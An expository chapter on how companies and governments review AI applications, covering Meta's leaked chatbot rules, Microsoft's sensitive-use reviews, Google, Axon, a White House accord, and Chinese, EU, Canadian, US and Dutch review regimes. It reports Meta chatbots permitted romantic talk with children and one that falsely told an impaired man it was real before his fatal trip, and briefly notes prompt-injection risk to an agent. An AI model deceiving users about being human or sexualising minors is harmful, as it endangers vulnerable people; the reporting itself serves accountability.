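Some people would object to the chatbot even if it saved six lives and caused one death, because it would tell a patient to wait, whereas an unanswered phone gives no advice. If causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one, a small net saving of lives might not be enough. A reviewer who takes this view could still approve the chatbot in that case but refuse it if it saved six lives and caused five deaths.

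### Meta's rules for its chatbots

In August 2025, Reuters reported on an internal Meta document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". The document, more than 200 pages long, defined what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's chatbots. One rule, quoted in Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids, report shows*, made it acceptable to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". According to the document, Meta's chief ethicist and its legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the rules.

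The rules did prohibit chatbots from describing children under 13 as sexually desirable, and *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails* quotes a rule against describing sexual actions to a child during role play. So the people who wrote the rules had considered what to prohibit, but they still allowed much that most people would rule out entirely.

Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages on romantic talk with children after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the passages were wrong and inconsistent with company policy, and that Meta should never have allowed such conversations. He also acknowledged that Meta had enforced its policies inconsistently. The company declined to provide the revised rules.

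The document also did not restrict chatbots from telling users that they were real people. A second Reuters story, reproduced on the Pulitzer Prizes' page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, describes a cognitively impaired 76-year-old man who died after falling while hurrying to catch a train. He was on his way to meet a Meta chatbot that had repeatedly assured him it was real and had given him an address. Meta declined to comment on his death.

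The day after the reports, Senator Josh Hawley ordered Meta to preserve its records for an investigation. In *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids* (2025), he objected that the company had retracted the rules only once they became public. Markey, in *Letter to Meta on AI Chatbots*, reminded Meta that he had written in 2023 to warn it about the dangers to minors. By September, Hawley was demanding documents from other technology companies too, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had declined to testify, according to the Office of Senator Hawley's *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (2025).

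In October 2025, *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (Mosseri and Wang, 2025) announced controls that would let parents block their teenagers' chats with Meta's AI characters. In January 2026, Meta suspended teenagers' access to the characters worldwide while it built a new version.

That August, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to prohibit users under 18 in the state from having romantic or sexualised interactions with its chatbots. He noted that Meta, after arguing at length that teenagers get around its safety tools, "expressed exasperated surprise" that they didn't use the chatbots as intended, according to PPC Land's *Meta faces $567 million abatement order over teen harm in New Mexico* (2026). *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026) reports that the order set no deadline and that Meta planned to appeal.

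### How an approval procedure can miss an obvious breach

Reuters did not establish whether the chief ethicist had read the passage on children or objected to it, so any explanation of the approval is partly a guess. One possible explanation comes from another rule, which let a chatbot claim that healing crystals are a typical treatment for advanced colon cancer, because "there is no policy requirement for information to be accurate". Whoever wrote this rule treated the absence of a company policy against the answer as permission to give it. Reviewers who work this way only compare company rules with each other, and may never ask whether an answer would hurt someone.

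Splitting approval between departments can also mean that no one makes the moral judgement. Lawyers may look for legal risk, policy staff for inconsistencies and engineers for rules that contractors can't apply. All of them could sign in good faith, each assuming that someone else had considered the ethics. A long list of acceptable and unacceptable replies encourages people to debate how much romantic or sexual conversation a chatbot may have with a child, when all such conversation should be prohibited.

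Outsiders saw the rule by itself, stated in one sentence. They could immediately compare it with a settled case, an adult employee who sends a child romantic messages, without knowing Meta's other policies.

It is also possible that Meta's staff noticed the problem and managers overruled them. *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026), a Reuters report carried by DZRH News, describes internal messages filed in the New Mexico case. In January 2024, Meta's head of child safety policy wrote that he did not think it "advisable or defensible" to create romantic characters under 18 for adults. In March, another employee wrote that staff had pushed hard for parental controls, but that the leaders of the AI team had resisted and attributed the decision to Zuckerberg.

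Meta accused the state of cherry-picking. Stone said the documents showed Zuckerberg directing that younger users should not have access to explicit chatbots and that adults should not be able to create underage romantic ones. The documents cited in the filing include no messages written by Zuckerberg.

The right remedy depends on the explanation. If reviewers overlooked the rule, Meta could have shown a sample of the "acceptable" replies to parents and teachers before approving them, and made one named person responsible for the moral judgement. If managers knew about the objections and went ahead anyway, showing the replies to more people would have changed little. The child safety staff would have needed the power to stop the launch, or at least to take their objection to someone who wasn't responsible for making the chatbots popular.

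## How do companies review their own AI applications?

Meta's own chief ethicist approved its chatbot rules, so knowing that a company reviews its AI applications isn't enough to assess its process. It also matters who has to report a project, who judges it and whether that person can stop it. Microsoft has described its process in enough detail to follow a single request through it.

### One police request with three uses

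A law enforcement agency asked Microsoft for a face recognition system to check drivers' identities at traffic stops, speed up check-in at prisons, and confirm prisoners' identities as they moved around inside. Microsoft's training page *Put responsible AI frameworks in action* describes how the company handled the request.

An employee first had to recognise it as a sensitive use, Microsoft's term for a use that needs extra review. Under the company's current wording, a use is sensitive if foreseeable use or misuse could:

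- have a consequential effect on a person's legal status or life opportunities
- cause significant physical or psychological injury
- restrict or undermine a person's human rights.

Meeting any one of these criteria makes a use sensitive. The hospital's discharge chatbot would meet the second, since a wrong answer could injure a patient. Microsoft explained in *Governing AI* (2023) that reporting a sensitive use is mandatory, but the person who has to report it may be a salesperson who could lose a deal by doing so.

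The report went to a "Responsible AI Champ", an employee who handles such questions for a local team. The Champ and the company's Office of Responsible AI gathered the facts and looked for past cases that could settle the matter. They then sent all three uses to a working group of in-house experts. A case that is novel and important enough can go to Microsoft's senior leaders, who make the final decision.

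The working group refused to support using the system in traffic stops, which it called premature, because mistaken matches in uncontrolled conditions could lead to wrongful arrests, with women and minorities at greater risk. It allowed a trial version for the two prison uses, provided that people kept control of the system, the agency trained its staff, and the agency and Microsoft reported back to each other. The agency also had to return to Microsoft before using the system for anything else.

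Judging each use separately let Microsoft reject the most dangerous one without rejecting the whole request. Its explanation of the prison decision is less complete. The conditions deal with errors and human control, but the account doesn't discuss whether frequent face checks would wrong prisoners even if every match were correct. Prisoners' consent couldn't settle that question, because they can't refuse the checks.

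Microsoft has since reorganised the reviewers, and by 2023 a Sensitive Uses team within the Office of Responsible AI ran the reviews and took the hardest cases to a panel of employees from engineering, law, human rights and other fields. The team ends a review by setting requirements that the project must meet to go ahead.

### The refusal in California

In April 2019, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company had refused to put face recognition in the cars and body cameras of a Californian police force. The officers wanted to scan the face of everyone they pulled over. According to The Star's *Microsoft turned down facial-recognition sales on human rights concerns* (2019), Microsoft had concluded that officers would hold innocent women and minorities for questioning more often, because the system had learned mostly from pictures of white men. Smith recalled telling the police that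 "this technology is not your answer", in remarks reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

That reason would disappear if the system became equally accurate for everyone. In its 2023 account, Microsoft also argues that society needed to debate such uses and pass laws on them first, an objection that better accuracy wouldn't remove. Microsoft later wrote a broader rule into the terms of its Azure OpenAI Service, which bar police anywhere from using real-time face recognition on mobile cameras, according to beSpacific's *Microsoft bans US police departments from using enterprise AI tool*.

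The Californian case closely resembles the traffic-stop request on the training page. In 2023, Microsoft wrote that it "turned down the deal", but according to the training page, Microsoft explained its concerns and the customer decided not to pursue the idea. Outsiders can't tell whether these are the same case, because the company's spokesman declined to name the customers it had turned down (Claims Journal, 2019). If they are, the case could be counted as either a refusal or a request that the customer withdrew, so anyone publishing a number of refusals would have to say which cases it includes.

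A refusal also binds only the company that makes it. A police force that Microsoft turns away can ask another supplier, and Smith warned of a "race to the bottom" without regulation.

### Microsoft's reviews in 2025 and 2026

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) counts more than 450 sensitive-use reviews from July 2025 to June 2026. More than 30% covered AI agents, including systems that operate a computer for the user. Nearly 30% covered custom systems for particular customers, and about a fifth of those were for healthcare and life sciences.

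The workload has grown quickly. Microsoft handled almost 150 sensitive-use cases in the eleven months to May 2023, and the monthly rate has nearly tripled since. A separate process that covers generative AI more widely handled nearly 2,500 products and features in the year to June 2026, compared with just over 1,300 cases in 2024. To cope, Microsoft has employees answer a few factual questions about each project, and software then assigns the project's requirements. Microsoft has added quality checks, which it needs because a team that understates its project's risks could get easier requirements.

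One of the reviews Microsoft describes in detail concerned Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send emails and manage calendars for a user. Reviewers worried that hidden instructions in a web page or document might hijack it. Cowork now asks for approval before sending or changing anything, unless the user has already given permission, and it can't open files that the user couldn't open. It also refuses to evaluate an individual employee's performance. That restriction protects people who may never use Cowork, and a review of security alone could easily have left it out.

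Another review covered Copilot Health, which answers medical questions using a person's health records and data from wearable devices. In one of Microsoft's examples, a user mentions calf pain but not a recent long-haul flight. Together, the pain and the flight can point to a blood clot, so the team designed the system to ask follow-up questions. More than 250 clinicians took part in testing, and Microsoft released the product in May 2026 to selected American adults.

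Microsoft's case study of Copilot Health names the tests but doesn't say how often the product misses an emergency, which the hospital's reviewer would still want to know. For Cowork, the company reports "a higher degree of resistance" to several risks without giving the failure rates. Readers can see that Microsoft considered sensible questions but can't judge whether the answers were good enough.

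The 2026 report also doesn't disclose how many projects the reviewers refused, so those 450 reviews could have led to dozens of refusals or none. Microsoft says that some categories of use are restricted and that its teams can't deploy another company's AI for them. It also said in 2023 that sensitive-use reviews had led it to decline projects. Since refusals alone are a poor measure of a review's influence, Microsoft could also publish how many projects changed substantially because of the reviews and how many its leaders approved against the reviewers' advice.

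### Google's principles and its outside council

Google published a set of AI principles in June 2018, after thousands of employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage. The principles listed applications the company would not pursue, such as weapons and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. Internal reviewers compared proposed products and deals with the principles. Reuters reported in 2021 that Google's cloud business had declined the year before to help a financial firm use AI to decide whom to lend money to. Reviewers feared that the system would repeat past racial and gender biases.

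In February 2025, Google replaced the principles with a version that has no list of excluded applications. In the new version, Google promises human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Google's leaders argued that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments sharing democratic values should work together on AI that supports national security.

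Even if that argument is right, the change made it harder for reviewers to stop weapons projects. Under the old list, a reviewer could stop a project by showing that it was a weapon. The new principles require the reviewer to show that the particular weapon would violate human rights or do more harm than good, perhaps in a debate with colleagues who know far more about defence. The old list bound project teams but not the company's leaders, who could delete it.

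On March 26, 2019, Google announced a council of eight outsiders to advise it on difficult questions about AI. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition to remove one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her positions on transgender people and immigrants. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew. Google dissolved the council on April 4, before it had met.

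Opponents of the appointment thought that someone who rejected equal treatment for some of the people affected shouldn't help set the rules. Defenders could say that a council without conservatives would ignore a large part of the public. Neither argument was about a particular application, and the council would have examined hardly any. Google planned four meetings for the year and gave the council no power over launches. Such a council might improve a company's general policy, but it couldn't replace the employees who review individual products.

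### Axon's board and the armed drones

In 2018, Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, set up an ethics board that gave outside experts on policing, law, AI and civil liberties a closer look at its plans. The following year, the board advised against face recognition on body cameras because the technology wasn't reliable enough and worked less well for some groups than for others. Axon announced that it would not sell such a product for the time being. The board had no formal power to stop Axon from selling one, but it published its reports, so Axon would have had to reject the advice in public.

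In 2022, Axon asked its AI ethics board about a small police trial of drones armed with Tasers, and a majority opposed the trial. A few weeks later, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Axon's chief executive then announced a plan to put Taser drones in schools, although board members had pleaded with the company to hold back. Axon paused the project within days, but nine board members resigned, leaving only a few.

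The two cases differ in what the company had to give up to follow the advice. In 2019, Axon gave up a product it wasn't yet ready to sell. In 2022, the chief executive believed he had a way to stop school shootings and wanted to act while the country was paying attention. An advisory board is most useful when a leader is in a hurry, which is also when the leader is most likely to ignore it. The resignations did make the disagreement public.

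Axon later formed an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began a trial of Axon body cameras with face recognition, the use that the first board had opposed. Axon can fairly reply that the technology has improved since 2019, but most of the people who explained what had to improve had left, so they could no longer tell the company whether it had met their conditions.

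### What six companies have promised the White House

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with the Trump administration. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes a four-point plan built around independent audits and internal controls. The accord set no dates, but the companies agreed on dates in December, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

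| Deadline | What each company is to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee on compliance |

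Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms of the September accord as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Microsoft isn't one of the six companies involved. The auditors have no deadline, and none of the five commitments covers publishing their findings.

The commitments mainly concern technical safety. For example, The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) mentions protections against unintended access to systems. Such controls serve a moral purpose, because a model that breaks into a hospital's network could hurt people. But none of the five commitments covers whether a particular use is acceptable, or who would be harmed if the model worked as intended. An auditor could confirm that Meta had a safety team, a timetable and a set of standards without checking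 what its chatbots are allowed to say to children.

The accord also covers only models and company procedures, not particular applications. A company could meet every deadline and then sell a well-secured model to a government that wants to track down dissidents. The new safety teams could review such uses, and the board committees could ask about them, but the companies have not promised either.

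### Is self-review just for show?

Critics accuse a company of "ethics washing" when it talks about ethics to look responsible and avoid regulation, while building what it would have built anyway. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger made this accusation in 2019, after serving on the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI. He had helped draft a list of uses that Europe should rule out, and said the list was watered down in the group's final guidelines under pressure from industry.

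Critics can find ample evidence in the companies' records. Google removed its list of excluded applications, and Axon's chief executive announced the school drones over his board's objections. Microsoft publishes the number of its reviews but not the number of refusals. A review can also help sell the product, since customers may ask fewer questions about an application when they hear that experts have approved it.

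The best argument for internal review is that employees see a design while it is still cheap to change. A regulator or journalist usually sees the finished product, after the company has spent its money and promised a launch date. For example, Microsoft held several sensitive-use reviews of its synthetic voice service, which can imitate a real speaker almost perfectly. It then limited who could buy the service, required the speaker's consent, and added technical checks that the speaker was taking part. People at risk of losing their voice can still use the service to save a copy of it.

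Microsoft's testers found that an image generator might depict children when nobody had asked for them, for instance in a picture of people jumping on a trampoline. They made the filters more sensitive, accepting that the system would also block some harmless pictures. An outside committee that met four times a year would probably never have heard of the problem.

Microsoft chose these examples, and some of the changes might have happened without a review. For example, a company selling copies of people's voices has legal reasons to ask for consent. Still, the changes are specific and reduce harm to people outside the company, and a review done only for show wouldn't need to produce any. It is therefore too sweeping to call all self-review ethics washing, but the charge fits a review that never changes the company's plans.

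The table compares the four bodies on three features that help to tell the two apart.

| Review body | Could it stop a launch? | Who sat on it? | What could the public see? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's sensitive-use reviewers | They set requirements, but senior leaders can decide novel cases | Employees | Yearly totals and selected cases |
| Google's internal reviewers | They turned down some deals | Employees | The principles and a few decisions |
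| Google's outside council | No | Outsiders chosen by Google | Its membership |
| Axon's first ethics board | No | Outsiders chosen by Axon | Its reports |

Reviewers rarely have both power and independence. The employees who can hold up a project depend on the company for their careers, and the outsiders, who can speak freely, only advise. At Microsoft, Smith and the chief technology officer, who also sets the company's technical direction, lead the council that oversees responsible AI. Reviewers therefore have access to people who can stop a product but who also want products to succeed. Employers can also cut the staff who raise problems. In March 2023, Microsoft laid off the team that had helped its designers apply the company's AI principles, although it kept the Office of Responsible AI.

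A company could let its reviewers block a launch until a committee of independent directors has considered the case. The product's managers could still get the launch approved, but they would have to persuade directors whose bonuses don't depend on it.

Axon's board had more influence in 2019 than its formal powers would suggest because its work was published. Companies have some good reasons for secrecy, such as protecting customers and not revealing weaknesses to attackers, but they can still publish totals or describe a refused project without naming the customer, as Microsoft did with the police request.

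Protection for dissent is the hardest feature to check from outside, because if reviewers keep their doubts to themselves, a company can truthfully report that nobody objected. Microsoft says it has updated its whistleblower policy to cover concerns about AI, but a policy helps only if employees trust it to protect them. In December 2020, Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, left after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Google said it had accepted her resignation, and she said it had fired her. Whichever account is right, a junior reviewer at Google could reasonably have concluded that objecting was risky.

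## Which reviews do laws and governments require?

A company can ignore its own reviewers, as Axon did when it announced drones for schools. A legal requirement makes that harder and can also cover hospitals, banks and government offices that use AI without developing it. China requires what it calls an ethical review. The EU, Canada and the United States require impact assessments that examine some of the same issues, and the Netherlands has a rights assessment written for its public bodies.

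### China's rules for research and development

On April 2, 2026, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other bodies published trial measures on the ethical review of AI. The measures apply to research, technology development and other activities in China that may pose ethical risks to human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development.

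The measures apply to projects, and no article requires a new review when a finished product goes on sale. But under Article 12, as translated by Geopolitechs, applicants for the original review must describe the software and hardware they plan to make, list its expected fields of use and users, and assess the risks of that use.

A developer of face-matching software would therefore have to discuss phone unlocking if that was the planned use. If a police force later connected the software to cameras on a van, it is unclear whether anyone would have to apply again. The project leader must report changes in the risks but may never hear about a customer's new use. A hospital that built a chatbot by adapting a language model to its own leaflets and patient records would probably be doing technology development, and so would need a review. If it bought the same chatbot ready-made, it could argue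 that it was not developing anything.

Each organisation is responsible for its own reviews and must set up a committee with experts in AI technology, AI applications, ethics and law. The general rules that China's Ministry of Science and Technology issued in 2023 require the committee to have at least seven members, including both men and women and someone from outside the organisation. The AI measures also require the organisation to give the committee staff, offices and money and to protect its independence.

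An organisation without a suitable committee can commission a government-supervised service centre to do the review. A research institute under MIIT planned to open one that would both review projects and advise companies, according to MLex's *China MIIT think tank plans AI ethics-review center as oversight expands* (2026). The measures forbid a centre from carrying out both the original and second reviews of the same project, but not from reviewing a project on which it has advised the company, so a centre could judge its own advice.

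### The six headings of Article 15

| Heading | What reviewers check |
|---|---|
| Human well-being | Scientific and social value, and whether the risks are reasonable given the benefits |
| Fairness | Choice of training data, and measures against bias, discrimination and "algorithmic exploitation" |
| Control and reliability | Performance in extreme conditions, users' ability to intervene, monitoring and emergency plans |
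| Transparency | Disclosure of purpose, logic and risks, and technical means of explaining the system |
| Accountability | Records of data, algorithms and models at every stage, and staff qualifications |
| Privacy | Protection of private data during collection, storage, processing and use |

"Algorithmic exploitation" usually refers to software that drives delivery riders and other workers too hard. The ministry's explanation, *加强人工智能科技伦理治理 保障产业高质量发展* (MIIT, 2026), adds that reviewers should check whether plans for controlling risks and handling emergencies would work in practice.

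Two of the headings, well-being and privacy, were added after the draft. The draft's five headings were fairness, control, transparency, accountability and staff qualifications, according to Xinmin Evening News' *人工智能时代的科技伦理* (2025). The final version moves qualifications under accountability. English readers can easily miss these changes because the translation published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, is of the draft. According to a note on CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, a translation of the final text is in progress.

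The well-being heading gives a committee grounds to refuse a lawful, well-built product if it would do more harm than good, but no heading covers alternatives to AI.

Some of the norms are also specific to China's political system. CSET summarises the draft as a check that technology does not endanger lives or "undermine the Communist Party-led social order". The final version still covers public order and requires an extra review for systems that can influence public opinion. The extra review is defensible because people in many countries worry about mass manipulation. However, a committee could also use these rules to refuse an app that helps people organise a peaceful protest, and that refusal would not rest on a widely shared moral norm.

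### Decisions, shortcuts and second reviews

A committee normally has 30 days to approve a project, refuse it or send it back for changes, although it can take longer over complex cases. A project sent back for changes must come back for another review, according to the Chinese text reprinted in the Institute of Physics, Chinese Academy of Sciences' *清风物语* (2026). The Geopolitechs translation mistranslates this option as "approval after modification", which suggests that a team can go ahead once it has made the changes.

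| Procedure | When it applies | Who reviews | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Most projects | At least five committee members | 30 days |
| Simplified | Everyday levels of risk, small changes, routine follow-ups | At least two members chosen by the chair | 30 days |
| Emergency | Public emergencies | The committee, with outside advisers if needed | 72 hours |
| Expert re-examination | Listed high-risk projects | A panel that the authorities organise | A further 30 days |

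The simplified procedure can only end in approval. If a member has doubts or wants to refuse, the case moves to the general procedure. Similarly, only a full review board can reject a study in the United States. In an emergency, a committee has 36 hours to review a listed project before it goes to the outside experts.

The list covers the development of three kinds of system:

- systems that closely combine people and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health
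- models and apps that can sway public opinion or mobilise people
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings with risks to safety or health.

The hospital's chatbot might count as the last kind if it told patients what to do about their symptoms without involving a nurse. After the hospital's own committee approved it, an outside panel would check whether the committee's opinion was reasonable and followed the rules. The committee would then make the final decision based on the panel's advice. It would have to review the project again at least every six months, compared with every 12 months for projects not on the list.

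This second review is the main protection against a committee that is too close to its employer, but Article 26 contains a large exemption. A project can skip the outside panel if the rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media or generative AI already require it to register or get a licence, and ethics is one of the conditions for doing so. MIIT presents this as reducing the burden on companies. China already requires many services that can influence public opinion to register their algorithms, so much of the list's second category could be exempt from the outside review. Whether the public loses protection depends on how carefully registration officials examine ethics.

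An applicant who disagrees with a decision has three working days to appeal to the body that made it. People the application might harm have no right of appeal, although authorities and organisations must maintain channels for reporting violations.

The measures have no penalties of their own, according to *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development* (2026) by SESEC, which represents European standards organisations in China. Authorities have to rely on existing laws on cybersecurity, data security, personal information and scientific progress, so it is hard to predict what would happen to a company that skipped its review but handled its data properly.

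No one has to publish the result of a review either. Organisations must register their committees and listed projects on a national platform and submit annual reports. Under the 2023 rules of the Chinese Ministry of Science and Technology, they must also make their review system and procedures public. A patient could therefore find out how a hospital reviews its AI projects, but not what its committee concluded about a particular chatbot.

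### The city pilot of 2026

MIIT tested the system in selected cities from June 1 to November 30, 2026. The cities were in provinces with national pilot zones for the AI industry, and each province nominated one or two. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) links the pilot to growing concern about algorithmic discrimination and emotional dependence on AI.

The cities were to help organisations set up committees, open service centres and carry out reviews. Provincial authorities had to conduct at least three expert reviews during the six months, according to SESEC's *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review* (2026). The ministry also planned a database of risk cases and more than five technical standards based on the reviews.

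In August, vice minister Xin Guobin told a press conference that multiple cities were being organised to carry out reviews, but he gave no figures (闫, 2026). The pilot ended on November 30, and no results were public in early December.

The results may be hard to interpret even when they appear. Each city writes its own summary report, and regions that do well can get publicity, funding and favourable policies, so officials have a reason to describe their reviews as successful. Three expert reviews are enough to find out whether the forms and deadlines work, but far too few to estimate how often a panel would stop a harmful project that a company's own committee had approved. It would be more informative to publish how many projects the committees sent back, what changed, and how often the outside experts disagreed with the first decision.

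### The EU's fundamental rights impact assessment

The EU's AI Act puts this duty on the organisation that uses a system, which the Act calls the deployer. Article 27 requires a fundamental rights impact assessment before the first use of certain high-risk systems. Two groups have to make one:

- public bodies, and private companies that provide public services, for most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, policing and access to benefits
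- any organisation that uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness, or to assess risks and set prices for life and health insurance.

The benefits office that scores claims would almost certainly need an assessment, but the hospital probably would not. If the hospital's chatbot counted as a medical device, it could be high-risk under a different part of the Act, to which Article 27 doesn't apply. The hospital could still need an assessment if the chatbot's work amounted to emergency triage, which is on the Annex III list. A supermarket chain that uses AI to screen job applicants doesn't have to do an assessment, but a city council using the same software does.

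An assessment must describe:

- the process in which the organisation will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
- the groups of people likely to be affected
- the specific risks of harm to them
- the arrangements for human oversight
- what the organisation will do if the risks materialise, including how it will handle complaints.

These items cover much of what a reviewer needs for the outcome test. They cover much less of what the norm test requires, because the organisation doesn't have to explain why it needs AI or show that the benefits justify the risks. It must send the results to the national market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act, but it can start using the system without waiting for a reply, even if it has reported a serious risk. The authority can intervene later if the system endangers people's rights.

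The organisation can reuse an earlier assessment in similar cases and build on any data protection assessment it has already made. It must update the information when circumstances change. Banks and insurers don't have to publish anything, but public authorities must enter a summary of their findings in an EU database. Most of the database is open to the public, though police and migration authorities use a closed section.

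Article 27 also requires the Commission's AI Office to provide a template questionnaire, possibly with an automated tool. The Act sets no deadline for the template, even though deployers must submit a completed copy. The template's wording will matter, because a vague question about human oversight would let an organisation answer as uninformatively as the hospital team did.

### The delay and the new ban

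The duty was set to start on August 2, 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 moved the date for the systems in Annex III to December 2, 2027. High-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices and machinery, has until August 2, 2028.

The Commission argued for a delay on the grounds that companies could not comply with rules whose supporting material was missing. The technical standards for high-risk systems were late, and many member states had not set up their enforcement authorities. Companies that guessed what the standards would contain might have had to redo expensive work. Small firms would have suffered most, since they can't easily pay lawyers to interpret an unfinished rulebook.

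This argument is stronger for developers than for the organisations covered by Article 27. A benefits office can work out who will lose money if the system's score is wrong, and who will answer their complaints, without a technical standard. It needs information from the developer about the system's accuracy and limits, and the duty to supply that information has moved to the later date too. But the EU could still have required public bodies to make an assessment with whatever information they had.

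Civil rights groups objected that the delay leaves people without protection from systems already in use. Suppose the benefits office handles 1,000 claims a month from each of its two groups, with the error rates given earlier. It would wrongly flag 180 correct claims a month, or 2,880 over the 16-month delay. An assessment might not have prevented any of those errors, but the office would have had to identify the people at risk and plan how to correct mistakes.

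The delay can also exempt some systems permanently. A system already in use when the rules begin is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A bank that introduces a credit score in November 2027 could therefore avoid the assessment for years by not changing the software's design significantly.

The same regulation added a ban, in effect since December 2, 2026, on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material, or sexual or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Lawmakers had called for the ban after people used xAI's chatbot Grok to undress women and children in photographs. A fixed prohibition suits this case well because almost any exception would be a mistake.

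### How Canada scores its systems

Canada's federal government requires departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they use a system to make, or help make, administrative decisions about people. The assessment is an online questionnaire that produces a score. Answers about the project, system, algorithm, decision, impact and data add up to a raw impact score. Other answers earn points for safeguards, such as consulting affected groups, testing the data for bias and letting people challenge a decision.

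Both scores are percentages of the maximum. If the safeguards earn at least 80% of the points available, the department takes 15% off the raw score. Otherwise, it leaves the raw score unchanged.

Suppose the benefits office gets a raw score of 52% and earns 82% of the points for safeguards:

52% × (1 − 0.15) = 44.2%

The deduction is 15% of the raw score, or 7.8 percentage points, and it moves the office from level III to level II.

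| Level | Final score | Must a person make the final decision? | Who must approve the system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | No | No special approval |
| II | 26–50% | No | No special approval |
| III | 51–75% | Yes | The department's top official |
| IV | 76–100% | Yes | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

The office may now let the system decide without a person, and it no longer needs its top official's approval. If the office had earned 79% of the safeguard points instead of 82%, its score would have stayed at 52% and both requirements would still apply. A single answer about training or documentation could account for that difference.

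The deduction changes a system's level only when the raw score is near a boundary. A raw score of 60% falls to 51%, which is still level III. The maximum raw score falls to 85%, so a system with that score stays at level IV whatever its safeguards.

Rewarding safeguards makes sense because they reduce the residual risk, and departments might otherwise do the minimum. But the method treats different protections as interchangeable. For example, the questionnaire gives credit for letting staff override the system. An office could use that credit to reach 80% and drop to level II, where a person no longer has to make the final decision. It would be safer to let strong safeguards reduce paperwork but still require a person to make the final decision for every system with a raw score above 50%.

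The total score can also hide a serious problem, such as a disabled claimant left without income, so reviewers should read the individual answers as well as the level.

Canada does require departments to publish the results, so outsiders can check those answers. For systems at level II or above, departments must also get experts to review the system, and must publish the review or a summary. The questionnaire also includes questions on whether the department considered options without automation and what would happen if it did not deploy the system. The office could give a weak answer and still proceed, but journalists and claimants could read it.

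### American rules and their waivers

US federal agencies follow memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It applies to "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as people's civil rights, safety or access to public services. It does not cover national security systems.

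For each high-impact use, an agency must test the system before deployment, complete an impact assessment, monitor the results and train its staff. It must also provide human oversight and a way to appeal, and consider feedback from users and the public. The impact assessment covers the purpose and expected benefit, the quality of the data, effects on privacy and civil rights, and costs. Someone in the agency who did not work on the system must review it, and a named official must sign to accept the risk.

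The signature is useful because an official who personally accepts a risk has a reason to read the file. Under the memorandum, agencies had a year to adopt the practices and must stop using any high-impact system that doesn't comply.

Much depends on the words "principal basis". If a benefits agency's score only selects claims for checking and an official makes the decision, the agency could say that the score is not the principal basis for any decision. But someone whose payment stops during the check still loses their rent money. Reviewers should ask what happens to people as soon as the system produces its output, not only what the final decision is.

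An agency's chief AI officer can also waive any of the required practices for a particular system. The officer must conclude in writing that following the practice would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. After a hurricane, for example, a relief agency might want to use AI to find damaged houses in aerial photographs. Waiting for a full round of public feedback could leave families without shelter, so waiving that practice would be easy to defend. Waiving the right to appeal would be much harder to defend, since a family whose house the system missed could appeal without delaying anyone else's aid.

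The chief AI officer must also promote AI in the agency, and so may see a safeguard as an obstacle. The memorandum limits this risk by requiring agencies to report each waiver to the budget office and publish a summary with the reasons. Small, temporary pilots can get a separate exemption, which helps agencies learn about a system but can also expose people to it before anyone has completed the usual checks.

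### The Dutch rights assessment

In January 2021, the Dutch government resigned over a scandal in which tax officials had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. Their tools included a risk score that took nationality into account. Later that year, researchers at Utrecht University completed the Fundamental Rights and Algorithm Impact Assessment (FRAIA) for the interior ministry. It began as voluntary guidance for public bodies. In 2022, parliament passed a motion calling for such assessments to be compulsory before public bodies use algorithms to make decisions about people.

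FRAIA is a script for a discussion. Managers, lawyers, data specialists and people who know the policy area work through it together and write down their answers. They discuss why the organisation wants an algorithm and which public values are at stake, then the data and the design, and finally how staff will use the output.

The last part deals with fundamental rights in seven steps. The team identifies the rights affected, checks whether specific laws apply and judges how serious the interference would be. The other four steps are the questions of the proportionality test.

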